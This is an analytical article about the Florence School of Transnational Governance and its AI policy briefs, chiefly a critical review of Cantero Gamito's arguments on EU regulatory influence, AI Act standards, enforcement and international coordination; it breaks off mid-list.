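# The Florence School of Transnational Governance: policy briefs and research on AI and technology governance

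## The school, its chair in AI and democracy, and how the briefs are made

The Florence School of Transnational Governance (STG) is the policy school of the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate university and intergovernmental organisation in Fiesole, above Florence. Six European Community states founded the EUI by treaty in 1972, and its first researchers arrived in 1976. All but three EU states are now members, and they and the EU provide most of its funding. Since 2022, researchers at the school have published policy briefs on artificial intelligence, which are short papers that set out a problem and recommend action to policymakers. The briefs cover subjects such as how far the EU's technology rules reach beyond its borders, how likely states are to coordinate, and how much control a democracy can keep over AI that it mostly buys from elsewhere.

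The EUI added STG in 2017 to its four departments, for economics, history, law, and political and social sciences, and its policy research centre, the Robert Schuman Centre for Advanced Studies, which dates from 1993 (EUI, 2025). According to the EUI's press release *A 'Pioneer' of European Education* (November 2017), the European Commission backed the school as part of its plan for a European Education Area by 2025, and Erasmus+, the EU's education programme, paid for a pilot phase. Miguel Maduro, the first director, wanted a place for debating "governance beyond the State", meaning rule-making on matters that no single government controls. The EUI (2021) later extended the idea "beyond the public-private divide", so that companies count among those who govern. AI fits this description because a few firms build it and many states try to regulate it.

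The school's main business is teaching. Its mission statement, the EUI's *Transforming Governance Beyond Borders*, covers teaching and training "current and future leaders" but does not mention research. In 2024–25 the school had 11 full-time and 24 adjunct professors, according to its annual review, the EUI's *Relive the 2024-2025 academic year in 10 steps*. They taught 55 new master's students, 31 working professionals on an executive master's, and 20 Policy Leader Fellows, who are mid-career practitioners selected from 990 applicants. Short courses reached far more people, with 1,581 participants in 41 training activities. The school designs some of these to order, such as a programme with the Italian foreign ministry for junior diplomats from the Western Balkans, or one with the World Bank on regulation for Romanian officials. The school also houses the European Digital Media Observatory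 (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers, media literacy experts and researchers who work on disinformation.

### The Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Democracy

In June 2021 the Spanish government's secretariat for digitalisation and AI agreed with the EUI and the Instituto de Gobernanza Democrática, a research centre in San Sebastián, to set up a Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Democracy at the EUI. eSmartCity (2021), a Spanish trade publication, reported that it was the first of several AI chairs that Spain planned. The holder is Daniel Innerarity, a political philosopher at the University of the Basque Country. According to his EUI profile, he also directs the Instituto de Gobernanza Democrática, one of the Chair's three founders.

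Spain paid. The terms are in the Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital's *Real Decreto 857/2021, de 5 de octubre* (2021), a royal decree that granted the EUI €1,395,000 for four academic years, from 2021/22 to 2024/25. The money came from NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, and Spain undertook to pay it in one advance. The annual budget was €348,750:

- €90,000 for a senior professor
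- €90,000 for two postdoctoral researchers
- €75,000 for conferences, training and visiting experts
- €24,000 for a part-time secretary
- €69,750 for logistics and support, which is exactly a quarter of the other four items combined

There was no competition for the grant. The ministry argued that only the EUI could do the work, and that consistent studies of AI's effect on democracy did not exist. This reads more like the justification Spanish law requires for a direct award than like a survey of the literature in 2021. Spain was paying for policy advice as well as scholarship, since the grant's stated purpose was to give public authorities criteria for judging AI's effect on democratic processes and to help them take part in regulating it internationally.

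Innerarity's programme is more philosophical. The EUI describes the Chair's task as conceptual, "rather than normative", and contrasts it with the views of enthusiasts who expect technology to fix what politics could not and pessimists who blame it for politics losing control. According to the EUI, both wrongly assume that technology can replace politics. The Chair's team asks what self-government and free political decisions mean when automated systems take part in decision-making. Besides Innerarity, the team page lists Marta Cantero Gamito and Júlia Pareto Boada as research fellows, Lucía Bosoer as project associate, Stefania Milan as research associate and Helga Nowotny as senior fellow. Five of the six advisory board members come from universities and research institutes. The sixth, Emilia Gómez Gutiérrez, works at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

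The Chair held its first official activity in June 2022, a year after the founding agreement, according to the EUI's *Highlights*. That October it launched REDemocracIA, a network on AI and democracy for Spain, Portugal and Latin America. In December the network held a seminar on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, and in January 2023 Nowotny gave the Chair's first lecture, on whether democracy will survive AI. These dates come from the EUI's *Activities & Events* (2023). The Chair was busiest near the end of its grant. In March 2025 it held a conference in Santiago de Chile with the UN's economic commission for Latin America, where the team presented a handbook on democratic AI policy for the region. More than 2,000 people followed the conference in person or online. In May more than 28 experts met in Florence for the Chair's fourth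 high-level policy dialogue.

The last academic year covered by the Spanish budget ended on 31 August 2025. Innerarity has kept the title since then. The University of Macerata's *AI and Democracy* (2026) listed him as holder of the Chair for a talk in February 2026, and SIPEIA (2026), the Italian society for the ethics of AI, did the same for its conference. Neither listing indicates who now pays for the Chair's work.

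### How a brief comes about

Some of the school's briefs come from closed meetings it calls policy dialogues, where officials, academics, companies and civil society groups discuss one topic under the Chatham House rule. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. According to the EUI's *Policy Dialogues*, the school held more than 40 of these dialogues between 2017 and 2021, and it publishes a brief on the main findings after each. The rule gets officials to talk, but it also leaves readers of these briefs unable to tell whether a point came from a regulator or from a company with a stake in the answer.

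Other briefs are individual work. According to the EUI's *STG Policy Papers*, the school's description of the series, the papers come from STG staff and from guests the school invites to write on a particular topic. Policy Leader Fellows also write some, and wrote four in 2024–25. There are three formats: a Policy Point gives information at a glance, a Policy Brief summarises an issue and recommends options, and a Policy Analysis goes deeper into one question. All three share one numbering sequence, which restarts each January. By the time it reached 2024/12, the *STG Policy Papers* listing held 123 items.

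The finished paper goes into Cadmus, the EUI's research repository, where EUI members must deposit their publications (EUI, 2026). Every STG policy paper is free to read. The entry for *Before AGI arrives* (Sucha, 2025) is typical. It has an abstract, one PDF, a permanent link, and a licence that lets anyone republish the text with credit.

Neither the description of the series nor the account of the dialogues mentions peer review. Editors or colleagues may well read the drafts, but readers can't assume that anonymous referees have tested the claims, as they would at most academic journals. This matters more for some briefs, such as Vladimir Sucha's, which argues that democracies have until about 2030 to bring AI under effective governance, before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, may arrive. The abstract puts the share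 of AI "computational resources and talent" in private hands at 85–90%. It gives one range for two very different things, computing capacity and people, and a referee would probably have asked how anyone measured the second. The abstract also calls for €5 billion a year of public investment. Both numbers are worth checking against their sources before repeating them.

The briefs carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, which matters here because views within the school differ. Innerarity has published a paper on what its title calls the "epistemic impossibility" of an AI takeover of democracy. According to the summary in the EUI's *Publications*, he argues against the belief that better data or more powerful computers could one day let algorithms run politics. Sucha, in the school's series, warns of "permanent democratic disempowerment" if governments act too late. The two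 positions do not strictly contradict each other, since companies could take power from voters without any algorithm replacing politics, but they start from very different views of what AI might do. The school has endorsed neither, so Sucha's arguments should not be read as EUI recommendations. The EUI does host discussion of such themes. In April 2026 its external relations service, rather than STG, ran an online debate on Europe's "narrowing window" to govern AI, which it announced as the EUI's *Before AI governs us* (2026).

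Publications must disclose their funding separately from the disclaimer about views. Under the grant decree of the Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital, every publication from the funded work must show the emblems of the EU and the Spanish government, along with a line crediting NextGenerationEU. The decree also bound the EUI to the work plan in its application and required certificates that it had met its objectives. These are ordinary conditions for a public grant. They govern activities and accounts, and do not require authors to reach any particular conclusion.

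The briefs are written for much the same people who take the school's courses. One course, the EUI's *AI and Governance*, ran online in early 2025, with nine live sessions over five weeks at a full fee of €2,500. The school aimed it at officials who develop AI policy or whose own field AI will affect, and the instructors included José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission. The Chair has its own three-day course on algorithmic fairness, which the EUI's *Chair Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* advertises to people who want to understand bias in automated decisions. Teachers probably use the briefs in these courses, but the public course descriptions name no set texts. The school takes the format seriously. Jakov Bojovic and Imogen Bayley, who wrote the last brief of 2025, published a book that year on how to write policy briefs.

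### The papers on AI and technology

Much of this work assumes some knowledge of EU law. The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which places stricter duties on riskier uses. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what online platforms must do about illegal content and other risks, while the Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits the market power of the largest platforms. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, caused by firms and foreign governments adapting to its large market.

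The EUI's directory for 2025 lists 21 STG policy papers: 16 briefs, four analyses and one policy point. Nine concern AI or other digital technology, and five of those are about AI itself. Members of the Chair's team wrote two of the five. Earlier AI briefs in the series include 2022/30 and 2024/06.

A number alone does not identify a paper, because the Robert Schuman Centre runs a parallel series. STG's 2025/13 is Cantero Gamito's *AI governance and the EU's strategic role in 2025* (2025), while the Schuman Centre's 2025/13 is about Japan's strategy in the Trump era. The safest check is the serial number (ISSN), which is 2600-271X for STG's papers and 2467-4540 for the Schuman Centre's briefs. The EUI lists the Schuman Centre's briefs separately in Cadmus. Hanspach and Sanchez del Villar Santamaría's *Unlocking the potential of AI* (2021), which grew out of a session between EUI experts and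 a European Parliament committee, looks like an STG brief but carries the Schuman Centre's ISSN. It comes from the Florence School of Regulation, which is part of the Schuman Centre.

The table gives STG's nine numbered papers of 2025 on AI and technology, together with two unnumbered publications from the Chair and EDMO.

| Number or type (all 2025) | Authors | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/02, brief | Modjadji | How can South Africa handle technological change, inequality and digital illiteracy? |
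| 2025/04, brief | Ismail | How are crypto-asset firms coping with rules against financial crime? |
| 2025/08, brief | Shengelia | Could a wider trusted-reporter scheme strengthen content moderation in states that hope to join the EU? |
| 2025/11, brief | Sucha | Why do the years to 2030 matter so much for democratic control of AI? |
| 2025/12, brief | Sucha | How can people preserve their agency as AI spreads? |
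| 2025/13, brief | Cantero Gamito | What is the EU's strategic role in AI governance? |
| 2025/14, analysis | Ismail and Muñoz González | What do central bank digital currencies mean for geopolitics, seen from the Middle East? |
| 2025/15, brief | Gori | What would protect the public interest in general-purpose chatbots? |
| 2025/18, brief | Bosoer and Innerarity | What does "AI sovereignty" mean? |
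| Handbook, Spanish and English | REDemocracIA | What would a democratic approach to AI look like in Ibero-America? |
| EDMO report | Motyl and colleagues | What platform data can researchers seek under Article 40 of the DSA? |

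## The EU's influence over AI and platform rules

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018 and changed behaviour far outside Europe. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) recounts how Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global business, and how legislators in California and Brazil drew on it for their own laws. Many in Brussels hoped the AI Act would repeat this success. In STG brief 2025/13 (August 2025), Cantero Gamito argues that the EU can no longer count on that happening.

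### Why EU influence might be falling

The brief does not number its premises, but the argument comes to roughly this:

1. EU rules spread abroad when the EU enforces them and has the market weight to back them up.
2. The EU enforces the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA weakly, because it lacks capacity and, more importantly, political will.
3. Europe has few leading AI companies and relies on computing power that others own.
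4. So the EU's rules carry less weight abroad than they used to.

The evidence for weak enforcement is mostly political. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" and hinted at retaliation if the EU kept targeting American platforms. Lobbying grew, and the Commission quietly dropped the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI claim compensation. Cantero Gamito takes the withdrawal as a sign of "regulatory fatigue".

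This evidence shows that the EU was under pressure, but less about how it enforced its laws. The AI Liability Directive never became law, so there was nothing to enforce, and Cantero Gamito gives no count of cases, fines or staff under the other three laws. The AI Act had hardly any enforcement record. Its first bans had applied for only six months by August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect that month, without fines for the companies that make them.

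The evidence on industry is stronger. EuroStack, an industry proposal for a European alternative to American and Chinese digital infrastructure, had not materialised when Cantero Gamito wrote. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026) cites a count of AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power, with 435 from the United States and 30 from the EU. Torchio's *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) describes the Commission's strategy of April 2025, which names five areas for intervention and aims to make Europe a "leading AI continent". Cantero Gamito welcomes the plan as an admission that influence needs industry behind it, but says it will work only if national governments align their priorities and private companies join in.

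The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which the brief hardly defends. California passed its privacy law in June 2018, a month after the GDPR began to apply, so a long record of fines can't have persuaded its legislators. They may have expected fines, and Cantero Gamito does write of "credibility" as well as enforcement. But in that case, other governments can copy an EU law because of the EU's reputation for some time before anyone checks how well the EU enforces it.

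The point about industry has a similar gap. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who developed the theory of the Brussels effect, traced it to the EU's reputation as a regulator and the size of its consumer market. Her explanation doesn't depend on European companies, and the best-known companies to embrace the GDPR, Apple and Google, are American. Europe's weakness in AI might still matter, because a government that depends on American chips and cloud services has more to lose from a trade fight over American platforms and so may enforce its rules more timidly. This version of the argument seems better than the brief's, and it would make industrial policy a way to protect enforcement.

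Before Cantero Gamito linked the two, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had published the argument that Europe's regulatory credibility depends on pairing effective governance with an ambitious industrial policy. Mok (2025), in *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence*, later urged Europe to turn "regulatory strength into strategic capability".

Her recommendations address both weaknesses. She wants the EU to treat enforcement as "existential", with bigger budgets and more technical expertise for national authorities, better mechanisms for cross-border cases, and support for civil society groups that sue in the public interest. On investment, she wants the EU to build up accessible computing power and attach conditions to public money, including open models and democratic oversight. She names EU laws on chips, cybersecurity and data that could help, but gives no sum of money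 or order of priority, which is a significant omission. Calcara and Bosticco (2025), in a policy brief published a month later, warn that Europe will find it increasingly hard to compete in every layer of AI, and recommend concentrating effort where Europe can create the most value.

Cantero Gamito also proposes a Digital Geopolitics Council, a permanent body that would advise on emerging technology and help the EU align its digital rules with its industrial policy and its place in the world. This is the least developed of the three ideas, as she does not explain who would sit on the council or whose decisions it could change. Elsewhere in the brief, she also complains that AI governance already has too many overlapping venues.

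### The trilemma

The recommendations rest on Cantero Gamito's argument that no policy can prioritise state sovereignty, individual autonomy and unrestricted innovation at once, and that advancing two of them typically undermines the third.

Software that sorts job applicants' CVs counts as high-risk under EU law, according to the European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*. If the EU requires tests for bias and a human who can overrule the software, the state keeps control and applicants get a fair hearing, but the developer must spend time and money on compliance before selling anything. If the EU instead lets developers sell what they like and leaves applicants to avoid employers who use the software, innovation and individual choice are unrestricted, but the state gives up control. If a government works with the developer to put every jobseeker in the country through the system, with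 no way to opt out, state control and technology both advance at the jobseeker's expense.

The case fits the pattern, but largely because of the word "unrestricted". Any rule that a state enforces against a developer is a restriction, so unrestricted innovation conflicts by definition with state control, whatever happens to the applicants, and with any right that an applicant can enforce against the developer. In a proper trilemma, every pair is possible. In the best-known example from economics, a country can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy, and capital flows explain why it can't have all three. On a literal reading of Cantero Gamito's version, only one pair is possible.

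If "unrestricted" is softened to "rapid", whether there is a conflict becomes a factual question, and the answer will vary from case to case. Crum points out that companies often can't earn enough trust for AI products on their own, so regulation can help create a market by giving buyers a reason to trust a product. An employer afraid of a discrimination lawsuit, for example, might buy CV software only because it had passed the required tests, and the rules would then help both applicants and careful developers. Cantero Gamito partly allows for this by writing "typically" and "often", which are weaker than her initial claim of impossibility. The weaker claim is plausible, but a policymaker can't use it to estimate how much a given protection would reduce innovation.

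### How standards fill in the AI Act

The AI Act does not itself settle how much testing CV software needs. It sets general duties and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which private bodies write at the Commission's request. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, explain the system, and Hennessy and Mügge add how it has worked for AI:

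1. The Act lists what a high-risk system must achieve, including sound data governance, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write standards that cover these duties. For the AI Act it did so in May 2023, on ten topics.
3. Committees of experts, who come through national standards bodies, draft the text and approve it.
4. An assessor checks the result against the law. Independent consultants usually do this, but for AI the Commission has taken on the job itself.
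5. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a product which follows the standard meets the duties it covers.
6. The developer, or in some cases an outside body, assesses the system. The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU.

For CV software, step 3 turns a general duty about data into a particular way of measuring bias. A developer may ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way, but that is harder and costs more, so companies rarely try. As a result, whoever writes the standard decides much of what the rule requires in practice. Hennessy and Mügge ask how much remaining bias is acceptable, and rightly say that technical experts have no special authority to answer. Gornet and Maxwell go further, arguing that no technical standard can certify that a system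 hasn't violated someone's rights, because that depends on context and needs a judge.

In a journal article, Cantero Gamito (2024) argues that relying on harmonised standards risks undermining democratic accountability unless standard-setting becomes more open and inclusive. The article focuses on the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three bodies that EU law recognises as able to write harmonised standards. The Commission addressed its request for AI standards only to the other two, CEN and CENELEC.

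Hennessy and Mügge place this decision in a longer dispute over who controls ETSI. Companies can join ETSI directly, and in 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had gained more votes there than the bodies that represent all interested parties. The EU then changed the law so that only national standards bodies take decisions on the standards the Commission requests. In *The Commission strikes back*, a commentary on Cantero Gamito's article, Kanevskaia (2024) warned that the Commission's treatment of ETSI could harm the legitimacy of European standards and the EU's global role in technology. ETSI has kept working on AI regardless. In January 2026 it launched a specification for continuously checking that an AI system still complies as it is updated and retrained (ETSI, 2026). By June its head wanted a larger role in AI, according to *ETSI chief eyes larger AI role as EU grapples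 with standards gap* (Preiss and Newman, 2026).

Cantero Gamito connected this research to EU influence abroad in the European University Institute's April 2026 seminar *Harmonising consensus* (2026), arguing that the AI Act's reliance on delegated standards limits how far it can shape norms elsewhere. The extent to which European bodies adopt international standards lends some support to her argument. Gornet and Maxwell report that about a third of CEN's publications come from the international body ISO, and 73% of CENELEC's from its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI includes the United States and China. Some of the rules the EU hoped to spread abroad could therefore end up coming from international bodies.

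Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, think the EU is less helpless than this. They examined more than fifty documents, held ten off-the-record interviews and identified eleven ways the EU can steer standards bodies. For example, it can withdraw legal recognition or funding, refuse to endorse a finished standard, or send officials to follow the drafting. In one case, European experts judged an international ISO and IEC standard on managing AI insufficient for the AI Act, and work began on amending it. The standard treated risk as a matter of an organisation's operations, whereas the Act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from confidential conversations, which other researchers can't check.

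The two accounts can be reconciled, because the Commission can reject a standard it dislikes but can't make private committees write good ones on time. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC paused their normal consensus process and gave six badly delayed drafts to a small group, and national standards bodies in Europe and the United States voiced concern. Hennessy and Mügge do not establish that the Commission forced this step, but they warn that heavy interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards, in which case the EU would lose influence abroad in exchange for control at home.

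### Deadlines and fines since the brief

The delay in the standards soon led the EU to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. Parliament approved the postponement in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it at the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The rules for CV software, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will follow in August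 2028.

This is good evidence for Cantero Gamito's view of the AI Act, although the amendments also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time. Cantero Gamito would probably want a different reform from Raposo's. Still, foreign governments have little reason to copy duties that the EU has not yet managed to apply.

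Enforcement against platforms has gone better. STG has published little on the subject. Of its nine numbered technology papers in 2025, only Shengelia's brief on trusted reporters is mainly about platforms, alongside the EDMO report on platform data. Cantero Gamito mentions the DSA and DMA only briefly. Since she wrote, however, the Commission has used both:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Law | Action by the Commission |
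|---|---|---|---|
| July | Google | DMA | Fine of €890 million |
| October | Temu | DSA | Backing for the company's action plan, after a €200 million fine |
| November | TikTok | DSA | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| November | Meta | DSA | Acceptance of commitments on reporting illegal content and handling complaints |
| December | Meta | DSA | Preliminary finding of a breach over scam advertisements |

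The Google fine is the hardest to reconcile with Cantero Gamito's brief, which reported a view of the EU's digital laws as "rules without teeth". The Commission imposed the fine despite American tariff threats, according to The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026). US pressure was supposed to prevent such a decision. The Temu case, covered in Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026), suggests that a fine can also change what a company does.

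But the Commission is slow. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns an investigation that began in April 2024, so even a preliminary finding took more than two and a half years. In the meantime, scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram produced billions of impressions in the EU. Meta can still contest the finding, and TikTok can presumably contest the one that the European Commission (2026) announced in its November round-up. A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission also often negotiates with companies. The Straits Times reported that Google would probably escape further fines because regulators were pleased with its progress, and EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) describes another case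 that moved forward because the company made promises.

By December 2026, the premise that enforcement is weak held up well for the AI Act but rather badly for the platform laws. If Cantero Gamito is right about how rules spread to other countries, the DSA and DMA should now be gaining influence abroad faster than the AI Act, though fines in Europe don't measure that influence.

### Would the AI Act have spread anyway?

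Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, has a different reason to doubt that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success, one that would apply even if the EU enforced the Act perfectly. The Brussels effect works best when a company can't easily make separate versions of a product for Europe and the rest of the world. AI applications are easier to separate this way than data flows on a global platform. A developer could sell CV software that meets the AI Act in Germany and a cheaper version in Texas.

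The Act is also hard to copy. Crum thinks other countries may well borrow its clear prohibitions and transparency duties, but most of the Act is procedure, and its method is still being worked out. National authorities oversee most high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and one approach may eventually dominate the other.

Crum expects something closer to what the scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call experimentalist governance. In this model, governments facing a shared problem try different solutions, watch one another's results and copy selectively, with no central rule-setter. The EU would learn from others as well as teach them. The postponement of the high-risk rules is at best weak evidence of such learning, since the EU delayed them largely because its own standards were late.

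Cantero Gamito treats the EU's declining influence as a loss that enforcement and industrial capacity could help reverse. If Crum is right, those measures may still be worth taking for people in Europe, but they won't make the AI Act a world standard. The EU would do better abroad by comparing results with other regulators. Cantero Gamito's own proposal for mutual recognition between states partly follows this approach.

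Crum's study is a forecast based on the text of the Act and the likely shape of the AI market, and he says it was too early to measure the Act's actual spread. The market forecast is probably the weaker part. He expects AI to be less concentrated than internet platforms, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that smaller, more efficient models can compete. That is plausible for CV software, but less so for the largest general-purpose models, which few companies can afford to train once, let alone in a separate version for Europe. If the Brussels effect survives anywhere in AI, it will most likely be with those models, for which the EU still relies on a code of practice and had not requested a harmonised standard by October 2026.

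## International coordination on AI

In brief 2025/13, which is only partly about the EU, Cantero Gamito argues that governments around the world are adopting similar AI policies without having agreed on much. She sees mostly imitation, which she calls "flocking", whereas scholars of international cooperation often assume that states design joint institutions deliberately to solve shared problems.

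### How governments come to copy one another

Suppose a small country has to decide what to do about AI. Its officials don't know how the technology will develop, and warnings about the risks make delay look dangerous. They fear falling behind in competitiveness or security more than they value the possible gains from an original policy, so they adopt a policy similar to that of a government that moved early. Then they sign joint statements and attend the same forums as everyone else. From outside this looks like international agreement, although nobody has taken on an enforceable duty. Cantero Gamito calls this "performative governance".

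The weakest step in Cantero Gamito's argument is from fear of loss to imitation. She supports it with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 work on prospect theory, which dealt with individuals choosing between gambles. They found that people often take bigger risks to avoid a sure loss, so a frightened government might just as well gamble on an unusual policy. Fear leads to imitation only if copying feels safer than acting alone. That may well be true of ministers, who can share the blame for a mistake that other governments also made, but she doesn't argue for it.

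She also uses one word for several processes. She writes that many Global South countries align with dominant models because they depend on foreign infrastructure, lack capacity or face geopolitical pressure. Having little choice is different from copying out of uncertainty. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of governments' public lists of their own AI systems, treats learning, competition, coercion and shared norms as separate ways for a policy to spread. It adds that similar documents may simply reflect similar administrative problems.

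Governments' published AI strategies look alike. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national strategies and found that 71 support AI research and 68 endorse ethical use. In 59, the government aims to become an AI leader, a goal they can't all achieve. Only 23 include a human rights goal, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Governments copying one another would produce roughly this pattern of shared language with little agreement on substance. But almost any government writing an AI strategy would promise to support research, whatever others had done. The sample also excludes strategies not written in English, and governments that publish in English are probably writing partly for foreign readers.

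If governments are converging on AI, they are doing so much more in what they announce than in what they enact. Cullen International, a regulatory research firm, counted comprehensive AI legislation in only three of 14 jurisdictions in *Global trends in AI regulation* (2025). *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) also describes significant differences between approaches.

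### Where the 5% comes from

Cantero Gamito borrows the idea of flocking from the study of animal behaviour. She writes, without citing a source, that a 5% shift in direction by a dominant actor can pull the entire group onto a new course. The number probably comes from research on how groups move, where it has a different meaning.

In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues noted that about 5% of the bees in a swarm can guide it to a new nest. The figure is the share of bees that know the way, not how far any bee turns.

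Their computer model shows how so few can lead. Each simulated animal avoids collisions and otherwise moves towards its neighbours and lines up with them. A few informed animals also have a preferred direction. An informed animal tries to head along *d* + *ωg*, where *d* is the direction its neighbours suggest, *g* is the direction it prefers, and *ω* is the weight it gives its own preference. With neighbours going north, a preference for east and *ω* at 0.5, the animal aims about 27 degrees east of north. Its neighbours adjust a little, then theirs do, and the group gradually turns. Larger groups need a smaller share of informed animals.

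In this model, followers can't tell which animals are informed, and leaders don't need to be dominant. But in Cantero Gamito's version, states follow "perceived leaders" and a dominant actor moves the rest.

People behave in a similar way under the right conditions. Dyer, Johansson and colleagues (2009), in *Leadership, consensus decision making and collective behaviour in humans*, tested crowds of 100 and 200. They told participants to stay with the group without talking or gesturing, and gave a target to only a few. Wu and Sun (2014), in *Computer Simulation of Leadership, Consensus Decision Making and Collective Behaviour in Humans*, tabulate the results for the crowd of 200:

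| Share who knew the target | Share of the crowd that arrived |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 89% |
| 10% | 100% |

The experimenters had only one group of that size and called the finding anecdotal. Wu and Sun's own simulation gave broadly similar results, though they had programmed it with the same instruction to stay together.

That instruction seriously weakens the analogy. People in the crowd followed because the experimenters had told them to stay with the group, whereas the brief needs to explain why states would want to stay together. States can also talk, bargain and walk out. And some people in the crowd knew the right target, but no government can claim to know the right AI policy. The research does show that a group can change course without a plan or a visible leader if a small part of it has a firm preference, but it does not provide a theory of how states behave.

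In the experiments reported in *Quorum decision-making facilitates information transfer in fish shoals*, a single replica fish strongly influenced lone sticklebacks, but groups of four or eight facing a risk largely ignored the replica until the researchers added a second. If states behave similarly, one early mover won't be enough. Following others can also help. Human groups in *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* succeeded more often, and agreed faster, when a minority of members had information. A small state may likewise do better with a well-tested foreign law than with one of its own, a possibility that Cantero Gamito hardly considers.

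### Predators

Some of the pressure on governments comes from powerful companies. Cantero Gamito calls them "predators", meaning actors that change what others do through leverage rather than persuasion. A company that controls large-scale computing power can decide who gets access and on what terms. One that builds leading models can influence what officials consider risky, and one with many engineers on standards committees can get its own methods into the technical rules. Governments also invite such companies to advise as technical experts, even though the companies sell the products under discussion.

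All this is plausible, but she names no case in which a company changed a state's AI policy this way. The Commission's complaint about multinationals' voting power at ETSI would have been a good example. The EU has leverage too, and *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes using the EU's exports of lithography equipment, which chipmakers need to print circuits.

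The metaphor also suggests, though the brief doesn't mention it, that small states might protect themselves by grouping together, as fish and birds do against predators. A cloud provider can ignore one country that asks for safeguards more easily than thirty with the same rule. Imitation could therefore help protect small states from the companies Cantero Gamito worries about.

### Paris and the crowded calendar

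Her main example of shallow agreement is the AI Action Summit held in Paris in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse its final declaration, and leading AI companies responded coolly. She concludes that the EU is growing more isolated. According to ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), the declaration merely acknowledged a need for cooperation on AI governance, and even that was more than Washington would accept. This supports her doubts about declarations better than it supports flocking, because although Britain may have followed the United States, other governments signed without either of them.

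The summit was also part of a longer dispute over who should make the rules. States decide in multilateral forums, while in multistakeholder forums they share influence with companies, civil society groups and technical experts. Cantero Gamito accepts that multistakeholder forums are a practical response to the wide spread of digital power, but thinks they can blur accountability and let companies capture the process. She also thinks smaller, more exclusive coalitions have sidelined the Internet Governance Forum, once a celebrated example of the multistakeholder approach. These coalitions coordinate faster but less transparently.

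Poorer countries have a weak position in either kind of forum. She writes that speakers from the Global South appeared on panels in Paris but had little influence on decisions, and that states with few resources can't keep up with every initiative. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) shows how many initiatives there can be. It describes about six weeks that summer in which the G7 brought AI executives into its leaders' meeting and the UN convened all 193 member states for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's telecommunications agency held two more events, and China prepared for its own conference in Shanghai.

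China used the occasion to offer the Global South an organisation of its own. On 16 July, 29 countries signed a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The founders included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*). President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South's call (Xinhua, 2026, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*). Membership gives these states a seat, but the stated aim of beneficial, safe and fair AI is about as general as the Paris declaration.

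### Recognising one another's rules

Cantero Gamito thinks universal agreement is unlikely and wants the EU to build coalitions with willing states instead. She favours a model that the Forum on Information and Democracy published in 2024, in which states voluntarily recognise one another's AI rules if those rules meet shared standards. The EU would then avoid the resentment that comes from imposing its law abroad.

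Suppose a Canadian company makes software that flags possible tumours on X-rays, and a Spanish hospital wants to buy it. Recognition might work like this:

1. Canada and the EU agree on what both must require, such as a minimum detection rate, tests across age groups and a doctor's final decision.
2. Each examines the other's law, regulator and testing bodies, and agrees to rely on them.
3. A Canadian body tests the software and certifies it.
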